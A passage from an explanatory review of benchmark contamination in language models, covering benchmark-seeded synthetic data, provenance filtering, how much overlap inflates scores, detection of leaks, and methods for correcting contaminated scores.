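Training on similar text produced no clear gain on any of the benchmarks, which the researchers take as evidence that duplication matters rather than similarity of topic. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The closest passages in Olmo 3's data weren't much like MuSR mysteries. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell by 14 points, which suggests that the training itself did some harm. On MBPP, training on similar text gave 48.8% and training on reworded copies gave 53.6% on the other half, but each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

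### A realistic amount

Models don't typically train on benchmark copies alone, so the researchers also tried mixing duplicates into ordinary training data. They based the amount on MBPP, where about 40% of the 0.1% of passages closest to a given problem were duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 passages overall. To match this rate for MuSR, they made four reworded versions of each of 125 mysteries and substituted these 500 items for 500 of the 10,000 examples in a clean training set.

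They trained three base models on the clean set and on the mixed set, for ten epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data.

| Model | Clean data | With reworded MuSR items | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

This is better evidence than the split-half experiment, since both versions of each model had the same amount of training. The result for Olmo 3 is the least reliable. There was no gap after five passes through the data, and more than half of the final gap arose because the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51%, which is about what guessing between two suspects would give. The two Qwen models show a clearer effect, which was already significant after five passes.

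I would be careful with the word "realistic", though.

The rate comes from short Python exercises, which are common on the web, while Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, a single benchmark made up 5% of the training data. A web crawl probably wouldn't supply that much by accident, but it is a modest share for a developer who deliberately generates training data from benchmark seeds. In the archive example, that share would be 100%.

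### Why deleting the seeds isn't enough

If a scored item gets into a few-shot prompt, the evaluator can drop it from the test and the other items are unaffected. But deleting the test items used as seeds doesn't restore a clean test if training on the generated data also raised accuracy on the remaining items.

Deleting test items that have duplicates in the training data can leave most of the score inflation in place. With Qwen3 8B, the model trained with duplicates scored about 71% on all 250 mysteries and the one trained on clean data scored about 60%, an inflation of roughly 11.5 points. Without the 125 mysteries that had duplicates, the scores were 68.9% and 59%, an inflation of 9.9 points.

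An auditor who had only the contaminated model would see 71% on the full test and 69% on a seemingly clean subset, and would badly underestimate the effect of contamination at about 2 points. This comparison reveals only the extra gain on the seeds and misses whatever gain they share with the rest of the benchmark.

If the developer chose her seeds at random, the model's score on the remaining problems is a fair estimate of how it would score on new problems from the archive, but not on problems from another publisher's book. The same limit applies whenever the training data and the test come from the same source.

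### Is this just ordinary learning?

A model trained on data generated from part of a benchmark may do better on the rest because it has learned something, and perhaps this shouldn't count as cheating. No teacher would say a pupil cheated by practising half the problems in a book and then doing better on the other half.

The MBPP results support this view. After training on reworded MBPP items, Olmo 3 gained 7 points on the other half of MBPP and 12 points on HumanEval. It seems to have become better at writing short programs, perhaps because Claude Opus 4.5 had written the new solutions and commented them line by line. Much of what the search counted as duplication is also what a programming course would teach, such as the algorithm for finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers, which programmers are expected to use on other problems.

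MuSR is harder to judge. Software generates the benchmark's mysteries from trees of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity. A model might learn the usual patterns in those trees and use them to pick the murderer, without getting better at reasoning about other stories. Olmo 3's flat score on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, fits that explanation. But the model scored 28% there, when guessing would give about 24%, and a test far too hard for a model may not show an improvement. Qwen3 8B did improve modestly on TrueDetective after training on the mixed data.

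ARC-Challenge, the related benchmark for ZebraLogic, was also a poor test. It consists of school science questions, so there was little reason to expect practice at logic puzzles to help. Only HumanEval closely matched the benchmark it was paired with, and the score on it went up. The study therefore gives good evidence that gains spread within MuSR, but much weaker evidence that they don't spread beyond it. A related benchmark on which the model started well above chance would be a fairer test.

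Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a bolder version of the objection, that developers may do well to train on every common task and that shallow generalisation is harmless if the models are useful. They accept this as a reasonable aim, but think developers who pursue it should say openly that they no longer strictly separate training and test data. That seems right, because even if everything the model gained was real learning, a benchmark that supplied the seeds can't show how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

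### Tracing the seeds

A variant's wording doesn't reveal its origin, so a developer can record which seed each training item came from and delete every item that descends from a test item. This is called *provenance filtering*. In the archive example, a single entry for the bakery problem would be enough to remove all 2,500 variants, including the one about the library.

In *MINDLOOM*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a filter of this kind. Their system breaks solved problems into reusable reasoning steps, then makes new problems by adding up to three of these steps to a simple seed question. The researchers deleted every generated problem whose seed came from one of three benchmarks they planned to test on. This removed 388 problems with seeds from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions), 188 from SciBench (college science) and 3 from AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition),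 leaving 10,854 of the original 11,433.

Benchmark material can also enter through the bank of solution steps, which drew on problems from HLE, SciBench and AIME 2025. The paper describes no filter on the bank itself, so a problem whose seed came from elsewhere could still include a step from an HLE solution. Steps are reused across subjects, as in the paper's example of a finance question that includes a step from a problem about calibrating a light sensor. Each step also keeps details of its source problem, such as numbers and conditions. Any leak from HLE can't have helped much, since the fine-tuned models still scored only 6% to 8% on it at the first attempt. The effect on SciBench is harder to judge because scores there were much higher.

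Tracing can also miss rewordings that were in the source material from the start. Shen and colleagues removed the 500 questions of the MATH-500 test from their source problems but kept other problems from MATH, the larger collection it belongs to. In 2023, Yang and colleagues found rewordings of 79 MATH test problems in the MATH training split. One test problem asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem asks how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. A record would correctly list the second as a training problem, so it would not reveal the overlap.

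Sometimes a benchmark item influences generated data without being the seed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software faults from 12 Python projects, in which a model reads a description of a fault and has to fix the code. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) generated 50,000 similar tasks by introducing faults into working code from projects outside those 12. A language model wrote each fault description from the code change, a test that the change broke and the output of the test run. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on some of these tasks solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, then the best result for an open-weight model.

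Kang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to train agents in *ThunderSync*. They report that, according to an appendix to the SWE-smith paper, a problem statement from SWE-bench Verified also served as a style example for generating the fault descriptions. So although the projects don't overlap, the generated text isn't fully independent of the benchmark.

The effect on the score is probably tiny. One description doesn't reveal how to fix the other 499 faults, and the style of the descriptions seems to matter little. SWE-smith trained a smaller model on tasks with different kinds of description. The model solved 7.7% of the benchmark after training with generated descriptions, 7.8% with the original human ones and 6.4% with a fixed template, and the margins of error were larger than these differences. Still, a provenance record that listed only the source projects would have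 missed the connection, so it would need to list everything in the generator's prompt.

Kang and colleagues checked for such links more carefully than most. SWE-smith stores its projects under altered names, so they restored the original names before checking for overlap with the benchmark, and found none. Another of their datasets contains tasks that a model repeatedly rewrote into new ones. If one of those tasks turns out to derive from a benchmark, their rule is to exclude its whole family. Even so, they don't claim that every test task was new to their models, because benchmark content may still have reached the models through pretraining or through the way others generated the data.

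## How much does overlap raise reported accuracy?

Training on reworded GSM8K test problems raised a Llama 2 model's score by 67 points in an experiment by Yang and colleagues, but other experiments have found no gain from exposure to test items. The effect depends on how many items the model was exposed to and how much each exposure helped.

### The formula

Let *f* be the share of test items the model was exposed to. Let *m* be its accuracy on those items after the exposure, *g* the accuracy it would have had on them otherwise, and *c* its accuracy on the clean items. The reported accuracy is then (1 − *f*)*c* + *fm*. Without the exposure it would have been (1 − *f*)*c* + *fg*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

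inflation = *f* × (*m* − *g*)

Suppose 150 of the 500 arithmetic problems leaked into a model's training data, so *f* is 0.3. The model solves 60% of the 350 clean problems and 95% of the leaked ones, but it would have solved only 40% of the leaked ones without the leak. Its reported accuracy is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 95 = 70.5%. Its true accuracy is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54%, so the inflation is 0.3 × (95 − 40) = 16.5 points.

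An evaluator who can search the training data can work out every number here except *g*. If she drops the leaked problems and reports 60%, she is still 6 points too high, because in this example the leaked problems were harder than the rest. They could also have been easier:

| Accuracy on leaked items without the leak | True accuracy | Inflation | Full score minus clean subset |
|---|---|---|---|
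| 40% | 54% | 16.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 60% | 60% | 10.5 points | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 66% | 4.5 points | 10.5 points |

The evaluator sees the same scores in all three cases, 70.5% on the full test and 60% on the clean subset. The 10.5-point difference equals the inflation only if the leaked problems were as hard as the others.

The formula leaves out any gain on the clean problems, like the one on MuSR. If the leak raised accuracy on those problems from 55% to 60%, it would inflate the overall score by another 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points.

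Inflation is also limited because *m* can't exceed 100%. The same leak can add at most 18 points for a model that would have solved 40% of the leaked problems anyway, but at most 3 points for one that would have solved 90%. So a small inflation may only mean that the model was already good at the test.

### Training on worked answers

Fine-tuning on test questions with full solutions produces large gains. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used six mathematics and science benchmarks, with 30 to 674 questions each, and had a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write solutions to a random half of each benchmark.

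They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary reasoning examples, with and without three copies of the benchmark questions and solutions. The copies made up about 16% of the larger training set. The model averaged 38.4% across the six benchmarks without the copies and 47.2% with them, an inflation of 8.8 points. The inflation was 7.4 points in a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

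The researchers also took four finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them on the benchmark halves alone. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.4 | 60.1 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 57.1 | 2.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 42.5 | 47.3 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.8 | 69.2 | 9.4 |

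These gains are less certain than the 8.8 points, because no comparison model got the same amount of extra training on other questions. Some of the improvement may come from QwQ-32B's reasoning rather than the leak. But the gains differ strikingly between models of nearly the same size that trained on the same questions.

After fine-tuning, the models became more confident in their answers to both halves by similar amounts, so some of the Llama model's 11.8-point gain may have come from questions it had never seen. If the whole gain had come from the exposed half, accuracy there would have risen by about 23.5 points, but the actual rise was probably smaller.

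This also made the leak very hard to detect. Detectors typically look for questions on which a model is unusually confident. Wang and colleagues measured how often each of ten detectors ranked an exposed question above an unexposed one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the best detector averaged about 60% across the four models. A developer could therefore gain several points this way with little risk that these methods would detect it.

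### How many copies it takes

Much smaller models, trained from scratch, need many copies of a test in their training data before their scores rise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly the maximum.

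The models had memorised the text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to practically zero, even for models that had seen hundreds of copies. By contrast, when Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on half of a benchmark, accuracy rose on the other half. Their models had 7 billion parameters or more and could already solve many of the problems, whereas a model with 344 million parameters has almost no mathematical ability to build on, so it can only repeat what it has memorised.

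It is hard to say what effect 100 copies would have on a commercial model. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, and the largest model in the experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up 2% of its training data. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need more than 140,000 copies to reach that share. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the share may not be what matters.

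A single copy had no measurable effect on accuracy, but it made the models assign much higher probability to the correct solutions. This shows that a leak can change a model's probabilities long before it changes its answers. In most cases the probability was higher than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could achieve. That estimate extrapolates from very small models, so the comparison with unlimited clean training is not very reliable.

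Singh and colleagues found that even one appearance in the training data was worth counting, which may be because many of their benchmarks were multiple choice, where a slight shift in probability can change which option the model picks. To solve a MATH problem from memory, a model has to reproduce a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens, and a single error can make the answer wrong.

For the same reason, the inflation depends on the temperature the evaluator uses. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, accuracy roughly halved for models with little exposure, but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily exposed ones. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up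 to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

Faulty scoring can also hide inflation from overlap. The researchers found that lm-evaluation-harness marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong until its developers fixed the problem in August 2025. Before the fix, a model that had memorised the entire test would have scored only about 70%.

### Questions without answers

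Exposure to the questions alone seems to raise scores little. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* using translation, where it is easy to leak the original sentence without its translation, or the reverse. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and, late in training, added ten copies of the test's original sentences, its reference translations, or both. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

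On English to German, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.0 with no leak, 31.6 when the original sentences leaked, 33.1 when the translations leaked and 40.6 when both did. Across all 13 language pairs, the average change was −0.2 points for the originals, 0.5 for the translations and 8.0 for both. So the leaked translations helped little unless the model could match them to the original sentences.

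The smaller model gained only 3.4 points on average from the complete pairs. Its scores started lower, which left more room to improve, so its smaller gain probably reflects a weaker ability to memorise or use the pairs.

Other experiments had similar results. Dubey's three models showed no detectable gain on 25 classification tasks after exposure to the test questions without labels. Wang and colleagues included test questions in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers but never shows it a solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.7% when trained with the test questions and 40.5% when trained without them. The Llama model scored 2.2 points higher with the questions, but some of these benchmarks have only 30 or 40 items, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect. The training was also short, and a longer run might teach a model the answers through the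 rewards.

### Test items or more of the same material?

A model that trains on leaked test items also gets practice with that kind of material. Measuring the effect of the leak alone therefore requires a comparison model that had the same amount of practice on different items of the same kind.

In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) compared training on test items with training on other items from the same source. They used GPT-2 Large, an old and fairly small model, and divided each dataset into three equal parts, with one for testing and another for ordinary fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they trained the model further on either the test part or the third part, which contained no test items.

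The researchers scored the model's summaries of news articles by how many words they shared with the reference summaries. The model scored 27.2 with no extra training, and 29.8 after extra training on either the test items or the other items. So the model had benefited from practice at summarising news, and seeing these particular articles made almost no difference. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model directly on the test items, as the last step of training, the score rose to 33.6.

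In question answering, by contrast, models that had seen the test items tended to do better than those that had seen other items from the same source. This makes sense because a short answer is easier to memorize than a whole summary, and reproducing it earns full marks.

Whether an experiment finds inflated accuracy can depend on the baseline. Leaked news articles added 2.6 points compared with no extra training, but nothing compared with the same amount of similar training. The full 2.6 points still matter when comparing the model with one that never trained on news summaries.

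### What later training does to a leak

Further training after pretraining can weaken the effect of a leak. Schaeffer and colleagues found that continuing to train contaminated models on new web text made them worse at predicting the test solutions, because the leaked text became a smaller share of their training data. They cite earlier work by Bordt and colleagues that found the same for multiple-choice benchmarks.

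Fine-tuning on MATH's training split improved predictions of the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set, and worsened them for models that had seen more. The heavily exposed models got better at new problems but forgot some of what they had memorised, and the forgetting had the larger effect on their test results. A developer who saw only those results might think the fine-tuning had failed.

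Reinforcement learning can make contamination harder to detect while leaving most of the inflation in place. After Wang and colleagues' contaminated Qwen model had a round of reinforcement learning on clean questions, the best detector's success rate fell from 89% to 80%. The rate for detectors that used only the model's confidence fell from about 75% to 61%. The paper reports 7.1 points of remaining inflation, but that figure compares the model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. Compared with a clean model that did, the inflation is 5 points, down from 8.8.

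### Estimates from searches of real training data

In the experiments above, researchers planted the leaks. Singh and colleagues looked for accidental ones by searching the training data of four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models for text from 13 benchmarks. They compared each model's full score with its score on the clean subset. For the largest Llama model, the difference was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, 18 on HumanEval, and 10 or more on three other benchmarks. On the common-sense tests COPA and SIQA, the search flagged up to about half of the items, but the models did no better on the flagged items.

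These estimates have the weakness shown in the first table, since the flagged items may have been easier or harder than the rest. They may also be too high because, for each model and benchmark, the researchers tried many definitions of a match and kept the one that gave the statistically clearest gain. This favours definitions that happened to flag easy items.

The measured gain depends heavily on how overlap is defined. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, a rule based on shared runs of 10 tokens flagged 34% of the items. A rule based on runs of 8 flagged 68% and showed a larger gain. The 10-token rule had left many exposed items in the subset treated as clean, which raised that subset's score and made the gain from overlap look smaller than it was.

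In 2023, OpenAI removed exam questions it had found in GPT-4's training data, scored the exams again and saw little difference overall. But it searched with the 50-character filter that missed more than 90% of the duplicates in Spiesberger and colleagues' tests, so the remaining questions may have included others from the training data. The result shows only that the questions OpenAI found had little effect on the scores.

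In Singh and colleagues' results, model size had no consistent effect on the gain from flagged items. Larger Llama models gained more than smaller ones on about half of the benchmarks and less on four others, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag. The models already scored highest on those four, so the larger ones probably had little room to improve.

### Leaks through a random split

Randomly splitting one source into training and test data can put the same answers in both, even when no item appears twice. One well-documented case is EDB-Bio, a benchmark of biological hypotheses from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). Each item states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability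 that the hypothesis is true.

The researchers kept each hypothesis's own result out of its evidence but split the items between training and test at random. The result that settles a test item could therefore appear in training as evidence for another hypothesis. This happened for 0.6% of test items about drugs and gene activity, 10.1% of those about the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and 53.2% of those about links between genetic variants and human traits.

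The rates differ because the sources differ in size. There are about 115 million combinations of drug, cell line and gene, and the training evidence used only 0.4% of them. The data include a link between a variant and a trait only if someone has published it, and the training evidence covered 92.5% of the links that appear anywhere in the benchmark.

Igoe and colleagues found that removing the overlapping items barely changed the scores, even though more than half of the items in one domain were exposed. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over the three domains, the Brier score changed by at most 0.005 for the models they had trained on the benchmark, the best of which scored 0.177. A measure of how well the models ranked true hypotheses above false ones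 changed by at most 0.006. The genetic-variant scores changed most.

That small change came mostly from the overlapping items being easier, not from memorisation, since models that had never trained on EDB-Bio also did better on them. In the formula, both *m* and *g* were high. Only the items about cancer cells' essential genes showed signs of a leak, because there the trained models did better on the overlapping items and the untrained ones did worse. The effect on the Brier score in that domain was about 0.004.

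Training on the same source mattered much more than the leaked answers. By the researchers' measure, a model trained only on the other two domains kept 26% of the full model's performance on genetic variants and 70% on drugs. Removing the overlapping items can't reveal the advantage of same-source training, since the model has it on every item in the domain.

*Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) reports a much larger effect in translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German. The data were split by sentence, and all 33 documents in the test set also had sentences in the training data. One document supplied 804 sentences for training and 5 for the test. The paper compares a reported score of 61.5 BLEU with scores of 30.9 to 39.2 on clean sentences and puts the plausible inflation at 22 to 31 points.

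That range is probably too high. Ancient texts repeat stock phrases, such as offering formulas and the titles of gods, across thousands of inscriptions. Sentences made of these phrases are the most likely to overlap, and they are also likely to be easier to translate. The researchers retrained one model without any of the test documents, and its score on the 16 sentences with exact matches fell only from 77.9 to 73.3. Half of those translations were still in the training data, because they also occurred in other documents. Someone translating a newly found inscription would meet many of the same phrases, so it isn't obvious that a fair test should leave them all out.

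### When the ranking survives

Inflated benchmark scores can still rank models correctly. A weaker model outscores a stronger one only if its inflation exceeds the stronger model's by more than the true difference in their accuracy.

The risk is greatest when only one of the models being compared was exposed. The model in the running example has a true accuracy of 54% but a reported accuracy of 70.5%, so it would appear to beat a clean model with a true accuracy of 65%. Something similar happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Before contamination, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model led the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 11 points. After fine-tuning on half of the test questions, the Llama model scored 60.1%, against 59.8% for the clean Qwen model, a difference too small to show which is ahead.

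Rankings are safer to trust when the models have had equal exposure to the leaked problems. If two models both trained on the 150 leaked problems and each now solves 95% of them, any difference in their scores must come from the 350 clean problems. A 10-point lead on those shrinks to 7 points on the full test, but the order stays the same. This may partly explain why the ImageNet classifiers kept nearly the same ranking on new pictures.

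Models don't always gain equally from training on the same leaked questions, so their ranking can change even when they have all seen the same data. In Wang and colleagues' table, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen scores 6 points higher than the one based on Llama before this training and 3 points lower after it.

Contamination can exaggerate the gap between two models without changing their ranking. In Kocyigit and colleagues' English to German results, the larger model led by 9.2 BLEU points without contamination and by 15 points after both models had seen ten copies of the same test data. Someone comparing the contaminated scores would have correctly chosen the larger model but greatly overestimated how much the extra size helped.

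## Can a contaminated score be corrected?

An evaluator can sometimes correct a contaminated score if she knows which items the model saw and can estimate how it would have done on them without that exposure. In the running example, 150 of the 500 arithmetic problems had leaked, and the model scored 70.5% when its true accuracy was 54%.

### Dropping the exposed items

The easiest correction is to score only the clean subset. This works if the search found every exposed item, if those items were about as hard as the rest, and if seeing them didn't help the model with the others. In the example, the exposed items were harder than the rest, so the second condition fails and dropping them gives 60% instead of 54%.

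In *FlexiSLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a before-and-after comparison for a model that answers spoken questions aloud. They searched its training prompts for the questions in eight tests and found exact matches for 201 of the 553 questions in SD-QA and 60 of the 300 in Llama Questions. In each of the other tests, at most 1.5% of the questions had exact matches. SD-QA is based on the TyDi QA collection, and some of the training prompts came from that collection too, which probably explains much of the overlap.

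They then removed the matching questions and rescored FlexiSLM and six other models. The overall score is the average of all eight tests, on a scale of 0 to 100. The ranks go up to 12 because FlexiSLM is ranked in six settings, but the table shows only the main one.

| Model | SD-QA before | SD-QA after | Overall before | Overall after | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 62 | 56 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 1 |
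| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 54 | 49 | 67.3 | 66.2 | 2 |
| FlexiSLM-7B | 60 | 50 | 67.2 | 65.9 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 52 | 49 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 7 |
| Mimo-Audio-7B | 47 | 44 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 9 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 37 | 35 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 10 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 45 | 40 | 55.2 | 54.8 | 12 |

The overall ranks stayed the same, but some gaps between models changed. FlexiSLM's lead over Qwen2.5-Omni on SD-QA shrank from 8 points to 1. In a faster setting that uses half as many speech tokens, FlexiSLM's overall lead over Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 1 point to 0.2.

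Every model did worse on SD-QA without the removed questions, so those questions were probably easier than the rest. Many ask for common facts, such as what language Chechens speak. The six other models fell by 4 points on average. If FlexiSLM would also have fallen by 4 points without the exposure, then the exposure accounts for only 6 points of its 10-point drop, and its corrected score on the full test is about 54%. The clean subset's 50% would then be too low, whereas in the arithmetic example the clean score was too high. This estimate assumes that the other models had not trained on the same questions, but they may well have, since the questions are public.

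Li and colleagues also defined a match strictly. They removed only the 60 Llama Questions that exactly matched a training prompt, although 99 resembled one by a looser measure of shared phrases.

### Rewording the test

Rewriting the leaked items instead of dropping them keeps the test at full length, but it assumes that the model's advantage depends on the original wording and that the rewritten items are as hard as the originals. If the model has learned the steps of the leaked problems as well as their answers, and solves 80% of the reworded versions, its score on the reworded test is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%, which is still 12 points too high.

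In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 rewriting methods on five benchmarks. They deliberately contaminated ten models that had passed three contamination checks. In the mild version, they mixed the benchmark into 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained on the benchmark alone for three passes.

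They judged each method by two measures. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting. *Resistance* is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. Both compare results question by question, because a model can have the same accuracy on two tests while solving different questions on each. The table shows some of the results for MMLU.

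| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| New syntax, synonyms and back-translation | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| New recall questions based on the old ones | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

Light rewriting made almost no difference to resistance. Of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning, none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The other four methods used a language model to write new questions based on the old ones. They were much more resistant on the two benchmarks where Sun and colleagues could apply them, but had low fidelity.

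Heavy rewriting can damage a question. One method changed a question about the voting age to ask about the United States, which made the benchmark's answer wrong. Another replaced a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction with one that asked for a comparison of several reactions.

A test can have low fidelity and still measure accuracy well. Suppose a clean model has 60% accuracy and takes a second test made of new problems from the same source. If the problems in the two tests are paired at random, the model gets the same result on both problems in a pair with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so the new test would have a fidelity of only 0.52. Fidelity measures whether a rewritten question still works like the original, which matters if nobody will check the questions by hand.

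Resistance is also an imperfect measure, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers for reasons other than memorisation. But that is no reason to favour the lighter methods, which did little better than no rewriting.

Changing a problem's numbers is safer when software can check any answer. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) contains 121 competition problems built this way. One asks for an *n* × *n* grid of numbers with certain properties, where *n* can be anything from 6 to 15. Its *robust accuracy* counts a problem as solved only if the model solves several versions of it. This rules out a memorised answer, but not a memorised method that works for every *n*.

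### Predicting the score from another test

If a model scores 72% on a benchmark and 60% on a reworded version, the 12-point difference may only mean that the rewording made the questions harder. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for this by running other models on both tests. They use 20 reference models and a random guesser, sort the scores on each test, and match them by rank, so that the third-best score on one test corresponds to the third-best on the other. A smooth curve through these points predicts a score on the original benchmark from a score on the second test. The estimated inflation is

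*δ* = *S*(original) − *H*(*S*(second test))

where *S* is the model's score and *H* is the curve. In the paper's illustration, a score of 60% on the second test corresponds to 37% on the original. A model that scores 72% on the original is therefore 35 points above what the other models' results would suggest.

The second test can be a reworded version of the benchmark, a set of new questions in the same style, or a *control benchmark* that tests the same ability with different material. The choice greatly affects the estimated inflation. When Dekoninck and colleagues deliberately contaminated small models, their estimate on GSM8K was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. The reworded test also failed to detect contamination in the models trained on reworded items or trained on the benchmark only once, which they think are more likely cases in practice.

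Their estimates using new questions closely matched the true effect (*r*² = 0.94). But they had trained each model on half of a benchmark and treated the difference in scores between the two halves as the true effect. That difference leaves out any gain common to both halves, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues later found on MuSR.

A control benchmark would reveal such a gain, because practice on the original source should help much less with different material. In the running example, the evaluator could use a book from another publisher. Suppose the model scores 48% on the book, and clean models with that score usually get 54% on the archive. The predicted archive score is then 54%, which happens to be the true accuracy. But this prediction is for a typical model. If clean models that score 48% on the book range from 49% to 59% on the archive, the correction could easily be 5 points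 off, and the evaluator would mistake any real strength on the archive's kind of problem for contamination.

A control benchmark can mislead badly, as it did for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, and a comparison with MathQA estimated the inflation at 36 points. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while MathQA is multiple-choice and, as the researchers ran it, required an immediate answer. They suspect that Phi-2 had learned to reason step by step but couldn't do so on MathQA. When they used new questions in the style of GSM8K as the control instead, the same method found no significant inflation.

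The method also depends on the reference models. If they have all seen the benchmark, *δ* measures only how much more a model gained than they did. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and dropped Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score of 39% appeared to be about 8 points too high.

### Spiking the training data

A developer can correct a contaminated score better than an outsider can by preparing before training starts. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose *spiking*, which means deliberately inserting a few test items into the training data a known number of times. After training, the developer can compare the model's behavior on items it has certainly seen with its behavior on items it has certainly not seen, and use the difference to judge the rest of the test.

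The researchers tested the idea on a pair of Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. Both models had the same training, except that the *perturbed* model's data also included items from five benchmarks, with each item repeated 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The *standard* model's score therefore shows what the perturbed model would have scored without those items, which developers normally can't observe.

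A correction needs two estimates for each test item *i*: the probability *pᵢ* that the model has seen the item, and the probability *qᵢ* that it would have answered correctly without seeing it. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Wei and colleagues compare four estimators for a test of *n* items. The last column gives each one's result for the arithmetic example, assuming that *p* and *q* are perfect.

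| Estimator | Formula | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ* | Makes no correction | 70.5% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Σ (1 − *pᵢ*) *yᵢ* / Σ (1 − *pᵢ*) | Gives less weight to items the model has probably seen | 60% |
| Imputation | (1/*n*) Σ *qᵢ* | Replaces every result with a prediction | 54% |
| Combined | (1/*n*) Σ [*pᵢqᵢ* + (1 − *pᵢ*) *yᵢ*] | Replaces results only as far as the model has probably seen the item | 54% |

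Weighting is a gradual version of dropping the exposed items, so at best it gives the clean subset's 60%. The combined estimator keeps the real results on the 350 clean problems and replaces the actual 95% on the leaked ones with the predicted 40%, which gives the true 54%.

Real predictors are imperfect. Suppose *p* is 0.8 for every leaked problem and 0.1 for every clean one. Weighting then gives 63% and the combined estimator gives 57.3%, even if *q* is right on average. If *q* is 60% for the leaked problems, as it is for the others, even though the leaked ones were harder, the combined estimator gives 60%, however accurate *p* is.

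To estimate *p*, the researchers measured how predictable each item's text was to the model. Their best version of this measure, Min-K%++, is based mainly on the words that were least likely according to the model. They turned it into a probability with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to items whose status is known. To estimate *q*, they measured how confident a different model, Qwen3 8B, was in the correct answer and scaled that in the same way.

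They then drew 1,000 test sets of 500 items from each benchmark, with 30% of the items exposed, as in the arithmetic example. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) on MMLU in percentage points. In the first three columns, exposure was unrelated to difficulty. In the last three, the exposed items were easy, medium or hard for the standard model, and the perturbed model had seen each one 64 or 256 times.

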